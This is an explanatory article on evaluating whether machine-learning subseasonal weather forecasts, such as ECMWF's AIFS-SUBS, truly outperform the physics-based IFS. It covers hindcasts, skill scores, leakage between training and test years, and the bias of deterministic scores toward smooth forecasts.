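# Judging whether a data-driven subseasonal forecast beats a physics-based operational model

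## Subseasonal forecasts and the systems being compared

A subseasonal forecast predicts the average weather over a period, usually one week, that falls two to six weeks ahead. It covers the gap between ordinary weather forecasts, which extend to about two weeks, and seasonal outlooks for the coming months. Farmers, water managers and energy suppliers make decisions at this range. Weather services have mostly made subseasonal forecasts with dynamical models, programs that step the physical equations of the atmosphere and ocean forward in time. The usual benchmark is the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning* (Guan, Mouatadid and colleagues, 2026) calls it the gold standard for this range.

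The newer systems are data-driven models, which learn to forecast from past weather data and take no dynamical forecast as input. They are already competitive with physics-based models up to about two weeks ahead. In December 2026 ECMWF began running its own data-driven model for the subseasonal range, experimentally and in real time. According to ECMWF's announcement, *AIFS-SUBS* (2026), the new model matches the probabilistic skill of the IFS from week 2 to week 6. Such a claim is hard to check because every system has little skill at this range and the differences between systems are even smaller.

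### Why weeks 3 to 6 are hard

A forecast starts from an estimate of the present state of the atmosphere, which always contains errors that grow. In 1966 Jule Charney and colleagues reported that small errors in an early global model doubled every five days. At that rate, an error grows eightfold in 15 days. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the familiar two-week limit on weather forecasting to an extrapolation from that doubling time. Errors stop growing only when the forecast differs from the real weather about as much as any two days of the same season differ from each other.

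The two-week limit is not absolute. Vonich and Hakim adjusted the starting states of GraphCast, a data-driven weather model, until its forecasts matched what later happened. Forecasts from the adjusted states kept some skill beyond 30 days. But the adjustment needs the later weather as an input, and nobody yet knows how to find such starting states in real time. In practice, forecasters still lose most of the information in the starting state after about two weeks.

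Karpechko, Butler and Vitart (2025), in *Signal, noise and skill in sub-seasonal forecasts*, write the problem as a sum of variances:

$$\sigma^2_{\text{total}} = \sigma^2_{\text{signal}} + \sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$$

The signal is the part of the weather's variation that a model can predict from the starting state and from slower influences such as the ocean, and the noise is the rest. The signal shrinks relative to the noise as the forecast reaches further ahead. Outside the tropics, skill usually becomes small after 10 to 14 days. Subseasonal forecasts therefore use weekly averages, because averaging cancels much of the day-to-day noise but less of the signal.

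The remaining signal comes from slow or persistent parts of the climate system. The best known is the Madden-Julian Oscillation (MJO), a pattern of tropical rain and wind that drifts eastward over 30 to 60 days and disturbs the weather far outside the tropics. *Evaluation of medium range machine learning models for sub-seasonal prediction* (2026) puts its intrinsic predictability at around five to seven weeks, while current physical models predict it 20 to 45 days ahead, depending on season and phase. Another source is the stratosphere. In some winters the ring of strong winds high above the Arctic breaks down abruptly, an event called a sudden stratospheric warming. Forecasters can predict one only a week or two ahead, as Vitart, Robertson and colleagues (2025) report in *The WWRP/WCRP S2S project and its achievements*, but once it has happened, surface forecasts for weeks 3 to 6 improve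 in certain regions. Dry soil can prolong drought and heat. The ocean also helps. Roberts, Keeley and colleagues (2026), in *The role of the oceans for subseasonal prediction*, ran the IFS with and without an interactive ocean and found that the ocean added about five days of skill for the MJO but made only a marginal difference to the main circulation patterns outside the tropics.

All of these influences are weak and intermittent by the time they reach regions such as Europe. To measure how much they could contribute, Karpechko and colleagues reran 180 winter forecasts from an ECMWF model with the stratosphere held close to what really happened. They compared forecasts of the North Atlantic Oscillation, the pressure pattern behind much of Europe's winter weather. In the original runs, the correlation between forecast and reality was 0.47 in week 3 and about 0.2 afterwards. With the stratosphere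 constrained, it was 0.52 in week 3 and stayed above 0.4. The gain is real, but a correlation of 0.4 accounts for only 16 percent of the variance, and no forecaster can know the future stratosphere this accurately. The gains were smaller for temperature and rain.

Forecasters call periods when one of these influences is active "windows of opportunity", because forecasts then deserve more trust than usual. However, an active MJO does not guarantee a good forecast, and between windows almost nothing may be predictable. Success at shorter range also does not carry over to subseasonal forecasts. ChaosBench, a public benchmark reviewed in *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026), showed that machine-learning models built for ordinary weather forecasting often do worse than climatology after about 10 days. Climatology is the distribution of past weather for a place and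 time of year, which anyone with access to past records can issue as a forecast.

### The IFS ensemble and its hindcasts

A single model run gives little information when noise dominates, so ECMWF runs the IFS many times from slightly different starting conditions. The set of runs is called an ensemble, and each run is a member. According to *Sub-seasonal range forecasts*, a page of ECMWF's user guide, the current ensemble has one unperturbed control member and 100 members with small changes to the initial state and the model physics. All 101 run to day 46 on a grid of about 36 km, with an ocean model coupled to the atmosphere. The raw forecast probability of an event is the share of members that predict it. For example, if 30 of the 101 members place the third week among the warmest fifth of past years, the raw probability of that outcome is about 30 percent.

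Until 27 June 2023, the ensemble had 51 members and ran twice a week. *Extended-range forecasts to be recast in next model upgrade* explains that ECMWF doubled the ensemble's size because 51 members cannot always capture small shifts in probability when the signal is very small compared with the ensemble spread. The history in ECMWF's *Detailed model description* can be summarized in four periods.

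| Period | Members in real time | Real-time runs | Hindcast members | Hindcast dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Until May 2015 | 51 | Monday and Thursday | 5 | Thursday |
| May 2015 to June 2023 | 51 | Monday and Thursday | 11 | Monday and Thursday |
| June 2023 to November 2024 | 101 | daily | 11 | Monday and Thursday |
| Since November 2024 | 101 | daily | 11 | odd days of the month |

The model kept changing within these periods. ECMWF lists 13 versions between January 2015 and May 2026, so a claim to beat "the IFS" may refer to a version that ECMWF retired years ago.

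The right-hand columns of the table cover hindcasts (also called reforecasts), which are forecasts the centre makes afterwards for past dates. For each chosen calendar date, ECMWF runs an 11-member ensemble of the current model version from that same date in each of the past 20 years. ECMWF's *Creation of SUBS-M-Climate* describes two uses for the results. One is verification, because live forecasts from any one version of the system are "far too small" a sample to establish how good it is, while hindcasts supply 20 years of cases at once.

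The other use of hindcasts is to measure the model's systematic error. A dynamical model run for weeks drifts away from the real climate toward a climate of its own. Suppose that for a town in a given week of March, the hindcasts average 8 °C four weeks into the forecast, while the real average over the same years was 6 °C. A new forecast of 9 °C looks very warm compared with the real average, at 3 °C above it, but it is only 1 °C above the model's own average, which is the more believable measure of how unusual the week will be. The distribution of hindcast values at the same lead time is called the model climatology. An anomaly is the departure from a stated climatology, and debiasing is the removal of a model's systematic error. For its operational products, ECMWF builds the model climatology from five neighbouring hindcast dates, 20 years and 11 members, which gives 1,100 values for each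 place and lead time.

To score forecasts, an evaluator needs a global record of the actual weather. The common choice is ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, which combines a wide range of observations into a gridded record from 1940 to the present. Most data-driven models also train on ERA5. ECMWF also produces the physics-based model used as the benchmark and now one of the data-driven models compared against it.

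### Three kinds of machine-learning system

The claim that "AI beats the physics model" can mean quite different things. In *The AI Weather Quest*, Talib, Loegel and colleagues (2026) group the entries to ECMWF's real-time forecasting competition of the same name by how much each takes from a dynamical model.

A data-driven system makes its forecast without using a dynamical one. *AIFS-SUBS* (Schloer, Tietsche and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail a system of the same name, in which a neural network receives the state of the atmosphere today and yesterday and predicts the change over the next 24 hours. The predicted state becomes the current state for the next step, and about 42 steps take the forecast to week 6. Random numbers fed into the network at each step make the members differ. One 46-day member uses about 1/200 as much energy as an IFS member, though on a much coarser grid and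 with 18 vertical levels rather than 137.

Post-processing adjusts forecasts that another model has made. Guan and colleagues' method, probabilistic bias correction, first turns an ensemble into probabilities for categories, such as the five fifths of the climatological range. One component shifts these probabilities according to the errors in past forecasts for the same place and comparable periods. Another blends the forecast with recent observations and climatology. The final forecast is the average of the two components' outputs. MicroDuet, the team's entry in the competition, applies this method to IFS forecasts and to a version of them that a neural network has corrected.

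Hybrid systems combine dynamical forecasts and historical observations in a single learned model. One example is FengshunHybrid, an entry from a team that includes the China Meteorological Administration. The distinction between hybrid systems and post-processing is not always clear. Guan and colleagues use "hybrid" for a network that only corrects the IFS ensemble, which Talib and colleagues would classify as post-processing.

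When a data-driven model beats the IFS, a forecasting centre could in principle stop running the IFS out to week 6 and lose nothing on the quantities tested. A win for post-processing shows that correcting the IFS forecast improves it, so the centre would still need to run the IFS. To find out how much the dynamical input contributed to a hybrid's result, someone has to run the hybrid without it. Talib and colleagues found that very few machine-learning systems significantly outperformed the leading dynamical ones over the first six months of the competition, and that those few relied on dynamical forecasts.

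Even a purely data-driven model depends on physics-based modelling. ECMWF produced ERA5 with a 2016 version of the IFS. The operational version of AIFS-SUBS replaces the physics-based forecast run, but it starts each forecast from an ECMWF analysis, an estimate of the current atmosphere that the IFS helps to compute.

### The skill score

Forecasters usually report quality as a skill score, which compares a forecast's error with that of a simple reference:

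$$\text{skill score} = 1 - \frac{S}{S_{\text{ref}}}$$

Here $S$ is the forecast's average error score over all test cases, by whatever measure the evaluator has chosen, and $S_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference's score on the same cases. A perfect forecast gets 1, one as good as the reference gets 0, and a worse one gets a negative value. The reference is usually climatology, which, for a forecast in five equally likely categories, assigns a 20 percent probability to each category every week.

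The best physics-based forecasts score near the bottom of this scale. Guan and colleagues scored IFS forecasts for weeks 3 and 4 over the years 2016 to 2024. After the standard debiasing, the scores were 0.07 to 0.10 for temperature over land, 0.06 to 0.11 for sea-level pressure, and near zero for precipitation. An IFS forecast of temperature or pressure thus has roughly 89 to 94 percent of the error of a forecast that never changes. These scores are global averages, and according to Vitart and colleagues, most of the skill is in the tropics by week 3.

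Small numbers of this kind make percentages treacherous. If models A and B have skill scores $SS_A$ and $SS_B$ against the same reference, the skill of A measured against B is

$$SS_{A|B} = \frac{SS_A - SS_B}{1 - SS_B}$$

If model A scores 0.10 and model B scores 0.08, A has 25 percent more skill, and its error is about 2 percent smaller. Guan and colleagues report that their correction raises the temperature skill of the debiased IFS by 26 to 37 percent, which corresponds to a reduction in error of roughly 2 to 4 percent. That may well be worth having, since the correction takes little compute to run, but a change in the testing procedure could also produce or remove a difference of about that size.

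### From raw forecasts to "model A beats model B"

*S2S-JEPA* (2026), a paper on a machine-learning model for this range, sets out its evaluation protocol in a single paragraph. Nearly every clause in it records a decision that other evaluators have made differently. Somebody who wants to end with the sentence "model A beats model B" has to settle at least the following:

1. Which years and start dates to test on. *S2S-JEPA* uses 102 Wednesdays between December 2023 and November 2025. Schloer and colleagues kept 2007 to 2011 out of training and tested on five dates a month.
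2. Which variables, regions and weeks count, and how to average over them. A model can lead on rain and trail on temperature.
3. Which score to use. Some scores judge a single best guess, others the whole set of probabilities.
4. How many members each system gets, and whether the score allows for a difference. The IFS has 101 in real time and 11 in hindcasts.
5. How to remove each system's systematic error, and with which hindcasts. For one analysis of dynamical models ECMWF built the IFS climatology from 242 hindcast values per start date, against the 1,100 in its operational products.
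6. Which reference forecast defines zero, and whether predicting the long-term warming counts as skill. *S2S-JEPA* removes a linear trend from temperature but leaves pressure and precipitation as they are.
7. Which data serve as the truth, and from which data each model starts. A model that trained on ERA5 may lose skill when it starts from something else.
8. How to rule out luck. Schloer and colleagues redrew their forecast cases at random 1,000 times to see how far the scores moved; Talib and colleagues ran a paired test on the weekly scores.

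## Which years to test on

ECMWF can test the current IFS on any of the past 20 years by running hindcasts. A data-driven model can run from the same past dates with a fraction of the computing, but its developers have usually trained it on the weather that followed those dates. A network with hundreds of millions of parameters can reproduce features of particular years that will not recur. Its score on those years then overstates how well it will forecast next winter.

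The obvious remedy is to test only on years whose data played no part in training. Few such years exist, because developers want as much training data as they can get and global records are poorer before the satellite era, which began in the late 1970s. *Evaluating Dynamical Fidelity through Predictive Structure in Physical Representations* (2026), a study of three data-driven weather models, uses 772 winter start dates between 1979 and 2025. Of these, 648 fall in 2017 or earlier, inside the training period of all three models. GraphCast's developers later refined it with data up to 2021, which leaves only 58 start dates outside its training data.

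A single year provides many nearly independent cases for testing forecasts a few days ahead. Much subseasonal skill, however, comes from slow events that are far rarer. MJO episodes occur a handful of times a year, and sudden stratospheric warmings occur in only some winters. El Niño, a warming of the tropical Pacific Ocean that shifts rainfall around the world, returns every few years. A two-year test may include one El Niño and one stratospheric warming, or neither, so the result can depend on how well each model happened to forecast a single event.

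Evaluators have tested on the training years and accepted the overlap, used the short period since training ended, withheld a block of years from the middle of the record, or frozen the model and waited for new weather to test it on.

### Testing on the training years

The argument for accepting overlap between training and test years is that developers train most of these models to predict only a few hours or days ahead. After many steps, a model is working from its own earlier output, which does not occur in the training data. Antonio, Strommen and Christensen (2025), in *Seasonal forecasting using the GenCast probabilistic machine learning model*, tested GenCast, a data-driven ensemble model from Google DeepMind that advances 12 hours at a time. They ran it for four months from 1 November in each year from 2004 to 2024 and compared its winters with those of ECMWF's seasonal model. They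 treated every year as out-of-sample, although GenCast's training data extend to 2018.

Three weeks into a forecast, the simulated weather has drifted far from the real weather, so a memorized 12-hour change is of little direct use. But GenCast also receives sea surface temperatures at every step, and those stay fairly close to the real ones. A network trained on the strong El Niño winter of 2015–16 could have learned which winds and pressures accompanied those temperatures, including those that did so by chance. Nobody can distinguish this from real skill using that winter's scores.

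A model can also do better on its training years because those years were easier. Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access*, tested forecasts of when the monsoon rains begin in different parts of India. For FuXi-S2S, a data-driven subseasonal model, they had only three unseen years. In those years, its probability forecasts for the next 15 days were worse than climatology. It did better over 2004–2021, which overlaps its training period. The overlap may explain the difference, but climatology was also easier to beat in the earlier period. By one measure, the error in climatology's probabilities was about 0.75 in 2004–2021 and 0.5 in 2019–2024, when the rains began closer to their usual dates.

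A dynamical model helps to separate the two effects, because hard years should lower its score as well. If $A$ is the data-driven model's score and $B$ the dynamical model's, a rough estimate is

$$\text{training advantage} \approx (A_{\text{seen}} - A_{\text{unseen}}) - (B_{\text{seen}} - B_{\text{unseen}})$$

Peings, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subseasonal Forecasting and MJO Teleconnections in Machine Learning Weather Prediction Models*, made 447 forecasts with each of two models, using October-to-March start dates between 2004 and 2023, and compared them with ECMWF hindcasts. SFNO-HENS is purely data-driven, and its developers trained it on data from 1979 to 2015. NeuralGCM solves the physical equations for the large-scale flow and uses a neural network for the rest. Its training data cover 1979 to 2019. Of the years tested, only 2020 to 2023 fall outside both models' training data.

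One score Peings and colleagues used was the correlation between forecast and observed pressure patterns about 5.5 km above the eastern North Pacific and western North America. For forecasts started in January to March, it was about 0.5 in week 3 and 0.2 in week 5 for all three models over the full period. In 2020–2023 alone it was about 0.1 lower, but the score for ECMWF's model fell by a similar amount, so the estimated training advantage is close to zero. The MJO results were also similar, with the models keeping a correlation above 0.5 for 31 to 33 days over the full period and 32 to 34 days in the unseen years. SFNO-HENS lost skill between days 15 and 30 in the unseen years, but its skill had also varied widely within its training years, and Peings and colleagues attribute much of the drop to chance.

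This is decent evidence that overlap does not produce a large advantage at these lead times, but it cannot exclude a small one. The four unseen years contain only 40 starts in January to March, so at any one location the standard error of a correlation near 0.4 is about 0.13. An advantage of several hundredths could easily go undetected, and competing systems often differ by no more than that.

Any error caused by overlap between the training and test years should favour the data-driven model, so a loss on those years is more trustworthy than a win.

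### The years since training ended

Catherine de Burgh-Day and colleagues at the Australian Bureau of Meteorology, in *Evaluation of medium range machine learning models for sub-seasonal prediction*, tested two medium-range weather models both inside and outside their training years. GraphCast was trained on data up to 2021, and FourCastNetV2 on data up to 2015. The team ran both models well past their intended range, with a single run per start date.

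The long test used forecasts started on the first of every month from January 1981 to December 2018. All 456 cases fall within GraphCast's training years, and all but the last 36 fall within FourCastNetV2's. The test compared these models with a nine-member ensemble of ACCESS-S2, the Bureau's physics-based seasonal prediction system. The short test used forecasts started on the 1st and 16th of each month from January 2022 to June 2024, which gave 60 cases outside both data-driven models' training years. It compared them with a nine-member ensemble of GC5, a newer physics-based model from the UK Met Office.

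The team scored weekly averages of near-surface wind, temperature about 1.5 km up, sea-level pressure and rain by their correlation with ERA5 around the globe. FourCastNetV2 does not predict rain. In the long test the results by week were as follows:

- **Week 1:** both data-driven models scored slightly higher than ACCESS-S2 on every variable they predict.
- **Week 2:** their early lead faded. De Burgh-Day and colleagues describe the models as broadly competitive with the nine-member average at lead times below two weeks and inferior to it beyond.
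- **Week 3:** they did about as well as a single ACCESS-S2 member, and the average of the nine members was best. Maps of temperature skill show them behind even a single member over the oceans, perhaps because neither model contains an ocean below the surface.
- **Week 4:** the order was the same as in week 3.

The short test gave a similar pattern from week to week, but the physical model did somewhat better against the data-driven models, most clearly in week 2. This difference could come from testing the data-driven models outside their training years or from the change in physical model. GC5 is several versions newer than the model inside ACCESS-S2 and ran on a grid of about 40 km instead of 60 km.

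The team also handled systematic error differently in the two tests. In the long test, they measured each model's anomalies against that model's own climatology. The short test covered only two and a half years, too few to build a model climatology, and one built from earlier years would have brought training data back into the test. The team therefore measured all anomalies in the short test against ERA5's climatology for 1981–2018, which left the models' biases in the anomalies.

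The difference between the two tests matters most for GraphCast's MJO forecasts. In the long test, they matched the ACCESS-S2 average for the first two weeks, but in the short test they were much worse than the other models' forecasts. GraphCast has a large wind bias around Indonesia, where the MJO passes, and in the short test that bias is included in the forecast error. De Burgh-Day and colleagues attribute much of the drop to this. Training overlap may have contributed, but we can't tell how much from these tests.

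The short period also contained too few MJO episodes to study, so the team lowered the minimum length of an episode from 14 active days to five. Even then, the GC5 forecasts contained no episode for one of the three starting positions.

The team expects the long test to overstate the data-driven models' skill and the short test to understate it. They find the broad agreement between the two reassuring, but warn that it could be a coincidence and call the approach a temporary workaround. The safest finding is that neither model beat the nine-member average beyond two weeks, even on the years that should have favored it. Each model had only one run, so we can't tell from this how a data-driven ensemble would have done.

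Unseen test years can be old as well as recent. Masiwal and colleagues also ran data-driven models on 1965 to 1978, before most of the models' training data begin. They could do this because Indian rainfall records go back far enough to check the forecasts, but starting states from before the satellite era are less accurate. Adding these years to 2019–2024 made most models look better, mainly because the onset dates were more unusual and climatology's average error rose by about a day.

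### A block withheld from the middle of the record

Before training AIFS-SUBS, Schloer and colleagues set aside 2007 to 2011 for testing and kept those years out of every training stage. They trained the model on 1979 to 2006 and 2012 to 2024. In its announcement of the model, ECMWF gives 1979 to 2015 as the period for the first stage of training, but also says that the five test years were left out entirely.

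Schloer and colleagues withheld a five-year block from the middle of the record. They kept the latest years for training because the model has to work in today's climate and because its final training stage uses ECMWF's operational analyses from 2020 to 2024. Testing on much older years would have meant using poorer data. They acknowledge that five years is at the lower end of normal practice, which is closer to 20. One year would have had too few stratospheric warmings and MJO episodes, while each further year withheld would have left less data for training.

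They picked these five years because the block includes the El Niño of 2009–10, the strong La Niña (El Niño's cool counterpart) of 2010–11, and major stratospheric warmings in early 2008, 2009 and 2010, all with modern satellite coverage. These events make the test informative about the main sources of subseasonal skill. But the block has more active periods than usual, so scores from it may not represent an ordinary five years.

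The five start dates a month gave 300 hindcasts of ten members each. The team compared them with hindcasts from IFS version 49r1 and scored bias separately from skill. AIFS-SUBS had significantly smaller average biases for most variables from week 1 to week 6. The reduction was largest in the tropics, where it exceeded 5 percent for most variables. But AIFS-SUBS was worse than the IFS there for the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface, and no better for sea-level pressure after week 3. Some wind biases in the Northern Hemisphere were about the same in both models.

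To assess skill, the team removed each model's average error and scored the forecasts with the fair continuous ranked probability score (fair CRPS), which measures the error of a whole ensemble and adjusts for its size. The table shows AIFS-SUBS's result relative to the IFS.

| Region and level | Weeks 1–2 | Weeks 3–4 | Weeks 5–6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Hemisphere, surface and lower atmosphere | slightly better at first | level | level |
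| Northern Hemisphere, stratosphere | slightly worse in week 1 | level | level |
| Tropics, surface and lower atmosphere | better | level | temperature and 500 hPa height worse, otherwise level |
| Tropics, stratosphere | better, except at the highest levels in week 1 | better | better |

ECMWF's statement that AIFS-SUBS matches the IFS from week 2 to week 6 is a reasonable summary of this table, but it omits that AIFS-SUBS did worse than the IFS on tropical temperature in the last two of those weeks. Its smaller biases also did not lead to higher skill after week 2, except in the tropical stratosphere. If the biases had not been removed, AIFS-SUBS would have appeared to beat the IFS much more clearly.

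Even five carefully chosen years contain few events, and this block had only four stratospheric warmings. For the one in January 2009, half of the AIFS-SUBS members that started on 13 January predicted the breakdown of the polar winds, and no IFS member did. This is impressive, but it is one case. To get a larger sample, Schloer and colleagues counted the warmings that occurred inside the hindcasts, whether or not they happened in reality. AIFS-SUBS produced 112 and the IFS 98, and about half of each model's warmings had a strong effect at the surface. These counts indicate that AIFS-SUBS simulates warmings realistically, but not that it predicts them on the right date. The team is similarly cautious about the model's gain in forecasting tropical cloud associated with the MJO, because that estimate comes from the same five years.

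Schloer and colleagues also warn that training data lie on both sides of the test block. A model trained on 2006 and 2012 has information about the climate just before and just after the test, so it only needs to fill in the years between. In real use, it has to forecast a climate slightly warmer than any it trained on. Forecasts that start near the end of the block can also run into the training years. A six-week forecast from 25 December 2011, for example, ends in February 2012, though this could affect only six of the 300 starts.

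Withholding a block of years from training helps only if later evaluators test only on those years. *ACE2* (Watt-Meyer, Henn and colleagues, 2024) describes a data-driven model of the atmosphere from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). The team trained it on 1940 to 1995 and 2011 to 2019, chose the final version by its performance over 1940 to 2000, and held out 2001 to 2010 as a test. Chris Kent and colleagues at the UK Met Office then used ACE2 to make seasonal forecasts of 23 winters, 1993/94 to 2015/16, and compared them with forecasts from GloSea, the Met Office's physics-based system. Those winters fall into four groups according to how the ACE2 team had used the years they cover.

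| Winters (December to February) | Number | Role in building ACE2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1993/94, 1994/95 and 2011/12 to 2015/16 | 7 | training |
| 1996/97 to 1999/2000 | 4 | choosing the version |
| 1995/96, 2000/01 and 2010/11 | 3 | mixed |
| 2001/02 to 2009/10 | 9 | none |

The Met Office's *Machine learning model demonstrates promising seasonal forecasting capability* reports skill "comparable (though lower)" than that of existing methods. ACE2's forecasts of the North Atlantic Oscillation had a correlation of just under 0.5 with observations, within the 0.3 to 0.6 typical of physics-based models. That figure combines all four groups of winters. Using only the nine unseen winters would remove the overlap but leave almost no information. If the winters are independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for a correlation of 0.5 is roughly 0.11 to 0.76 with 23 winters and about −0.25 to 0.87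 with nine.

The most unusual winter in the set, 2009/10, is in the unseen group. It had a record negative North Atlantic Oscillation and brought severe cold to Britain, and ACE2 forecast it poorly. Adam Scaife, who heads long-range forecasting at the Met Office, takes this as a sign that the model performs poorly in conditions outside its training data. He may be right, but one winter is weak evidence about the cause.

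### Live forecasts

If developers freeze a model and then forecast weather that has not happened yet, no information from the test period can leak into it. Schloer and colleagues therefore describe their live competition entries as a genuine test on the future, unlike the 2007–2011 block.

Live testing is slow. Their live test covered 29 weekly forecasts, from mid-August 2025 to mid-February 2026, so it did not include a full winter. A weekly competition would take almost six years to collect as many start dates as their 300 hindcasts. By then the developers would probably have replaced the model, and ECMWF would have upgraded the IFS.

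A live season can be a demanding test if the weather is unusual. In 2025 the monsoon reached southern India very early and then stalled, leaving much of central India dry for almost three weeks. Masiwal and colleagues found that two models, NeuralGCM and ECMWF's medium-range data-driven model AIFS, captured both the early start and the stall in forecasts from 20 May. India's agriculture ministry used the same two models that year in monsoon forecasts for 38 million farmers. The forecasts were useful, and the models could not have been trained on that season's weather, but one season cannot show how often such forecasts fail.

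### Leaks that the training dates do not reveal

A year can influence a model without being in its training data. *Can we create a 'race to the top' for weather forecasts* (2026) points out that developers also inflate reported skill when they choose a model's design, inputs, thresholds or regions by looking at test results. Suppose a team builds ten equally good versions, and chance moves each version's skill score up or down with a standard deviation of 0.01. If the team reports the best score, it will overstate the skill by about 0.015 on average. The actual overstatement would be smaller, because chance affects versions tested on the same weeks in similar ways. Still, at subseasonal lead times, a gap of 0.015 can decide which system comes first.

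Developers usually protect the test years by making their choices on a separate set of years. Watt-Meyer and colleagues, for example, selected ACE2 using years before its test decade. Peings and colleagues did not count 2016 and 2017 as unseen for SFNO-HENS, because its developers had used them as test years. For AIFS-SUBS, Schloer and colleagues compared scores to choose the length of the forecasts used in the final training stage, and they dropped stratospheric humidity after finding that it made forecasts worse. Their paper does not state which years they used for these comparisons. If they used 2007 to 2011, selection affected the hindcast scores to some extent.

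If a model was trained on ERA5 data for 2010, testing it on 2010 against rain gauges is still not a test on an unseen year, because both datasets record the same weather. De Burgh-Day and colleagues repeated their MJO tests with a different reconstruction of past weather and got consistent results. That is a useful check on the data used to score the forecasts, but it does not remove the overlap between training and test years.

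Normalization can also leak information from the test years. Developers usually rescale each input by subtracting its long-term average and dividing by its standard deviation, and the leak occurs if they calculate these from all available years. One test year out of 40 changes the average very little, but a long test period at the warm end of the record changes it more, because the average then includes warming that a real forecaster would not yet know about.

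A climatology that includes the target year can cause a larger distortion, especially in a short test. Suppose an evaluator corrects a model by subtracting its average error over $n$ test years, and the remaining errors vary independently from year to year with variance $\sigma^2$. The expected squared error after correction is

$$\sigma^2\left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)$$

With a correction from $n$ other years, as in real forecasting, it is

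$$\sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{1}{n}\right)$$

For 20 years the two values are $0.95\sigma^2$ and $1.05\sigma^2$. For five years they are $0.8\sigma^2$ and $1.2\sigma^2$, a difference far larger than most gaps between subseasonal systems. The first correction looks better because it is calculated partly from the error of the year being tested. Most of the effect cancels if both models are corrected this way, but correcting only one of them this way badly skews the comparison. Schloer and colleagues avoided the problem by measuring each test year against the other four. The same mistake in the reference forecast has the opposite effect, because a climatology that includes the target year is harder to beat.

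### Tuning of dynamical models

Past weather also influences dynamical models to some extent. Their developers adjust uncertain constants, such as the rate at which cloud droplets turn into rain, until the results look right for past cases. They also use hindcasts to judge whether a new version is better. Since ECMWF's hindcasts always cover the past 20 years, developers test successive versions of the IFS on largely the same years.

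A dynamical model has much less scope to memorize those years, though. AIFS-SUBS has about 230 million trainable numbers and ACE2 about 450 million, and training adjusts all of them to fit the record. The developers of a dynamical model adjust comparatively few constants, which apply in every year and within fixed equations. A change in the rate of rain formation seems unlikely to encode the particular weather of January 2009. Information about those years could more plausibly leak in when developers choose between versions of the model. *Can we create a 'race to the top' for weather forecasts* describes a traditional safeguard in short-range forecasting, where centres tested new physics-based models in real time after development had stopped, using measures the community had agreed on long before.

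Comparing a version's hindcast scores with its later live scores would help measure the effect of tuning, but the two are not quite comparable. IFS hindcasts have far fewer members than live forecasts, and Masiwal and colleagues observe that the hindcasts of dynamical models often differ from the operational set-up in other ways. Peings and colleagues found that ECMWF's model lost about as much skill in 2020–2023 as the machine-learning models did. ECMWF introduced the version they used in June 2023, so its developers could have checked it against most of those years. This is weak evidence that harder weather explains the drop better than tuning does.

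The physics-based model can also be the one with the advantage. In the test on 2007 to 2011, Schloer and colleagues kept those years out of AIFS-SUBS's training, while ECMWF could check successive versions of the IFS against them for years. Any advantage from tuning would have gone to the IFS, so the near-tie in the hindcasts is slightly more favourable to AIFS-SUBS than it looks.

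## Deterministic scores and what they reward

Deterministic scores, the simplest kind, compare one forecast value for each place and week with the value that occurred. Much of the early evidence that data-driven models can beat physics-based ones came from these scores. They work reasonably well for forecasts a few days ahead. At three weeks, when most of the weather is unpredictable, they can rank one system above another mainly because its forecasts are smoother.

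### Squared error and correlation

Let $f_{i,t}$ be the forecast for place $i$ and week $t$, and $o_{i,t}$ the observed value. The root mean square error (RMSE) over $N$ places and $T$ weeks is

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{TN}\sum_{t}\sum_{i} w_i\,(f_{i,t}-o_{i,t})^2}$$

The weights $w_i$ average 1 and account for the smaller area of grid cells near the poles. RMSE has the same units as the variable, and large errors dominate it because it squares each error.

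Correlations measure agreement in pattern instead. Rasp, Hoyer and colleagues (2023), in *WeatherBench 2*, a public benchmark for forecasts up to 14 days ahead, use the anomaly correlation over space. With $f'$ and $o'$ for the forecast and observed anomalies, its value for one date is

$$\text{ACC}_t = \frac{\sum_i w_i f'_{i,t}\,o'_{i,t}}{\sqrt{\sum_i w_i f'^2_{i,t}\;\sum_i w_i o'^2_{i,t}}}$$

and the score is the average over all dates. Subseasonal studies more often correlate over time, separately at each place:

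$$r_i = \frac{\sum_t (f'_{i,t}-\bar f'_i)(o'_{i,t}-\bar o'_i)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (f'_{i,t}-\bar f'_i)^2\;\sum_t (o'_{i,t}-\bar o'_i)^2}}$$

where the bars mark averages over the test weeks. The correlation over space is high if the map for a given week has its warm and cold areas in the right places. The correlation over time is high if, at one place, the forecasts were warmer for the weeks that turned out warmer. A model that issued the typical El Niño map every week of an El Niño winter could do well over space and still have no ability to tell one week of that winter from another.

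Both correlations use anomalies because any forecast that is warmer in July than in January would correlate strongly with raw temperatures through the seasonal cycle alone. Measuring anomalies against each model's own climatology also removes the model's systematic bias, which Schloer and colleagues say would otherwise dominate the scores at this range.

Weekly averaging makes a weak signal easier to detect. Suppose a steady signal accounts for 5 percent of the variance of daily temperature, and the noise has a correlation of 0.7 between days one day apart, 0.49 between days two days apart, and so on. Averaging over seven days cuts the noise variance roughly in half, which raises the signal's share of the variance to about 9 percent.

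### Why smooth forecasts score well

RMSE and correlation are linked. Bonavita and Geer (2025), in *Forecast verification using Information and Noise*, draw the forecast, the truth and climatology as the corners of a triangle and apply the cosine rule. If $a_f$ and $a_o$ are the typical sizes of the forecast and observed anomalies and $r$ is their correlation, then

$$\text{RMSE}^2 = a_f^2 + a_o^2 - 2\,a_f a_o\, r$$

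If the observed anomalies have amplitude $a_o = 1$, a forecast of climatology, which has no anomalies, has a squared error of 1. A model whose anomalies are as large as the observed ones has $a_f = 1$ and a squared error of $2(1-r)$. With no skill ($r = 0$), its squared error is 2, so its RMSE is 41 percent higher than climatology's (Persson, *User guide to ECMWF forecast products*, 2015, appendix). It matches climatology only when the correlation reaches 0.5, which few forecasts for weeks 3 to 6 achieve.

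Shrinking a forecast's anomalies can lower its squared error. For a given correlation $r$, the error is smallest, at $1 - r^2$, when the anomaly size $a_f$ equals $r$. At a correlation of 0.3, a forecast with anomalies of realistic size has a squared error of 1.4. Cutting them to 30 percent of that size lowers the error to 0.91, so the forecast now beats climatology even though it contains the same information.

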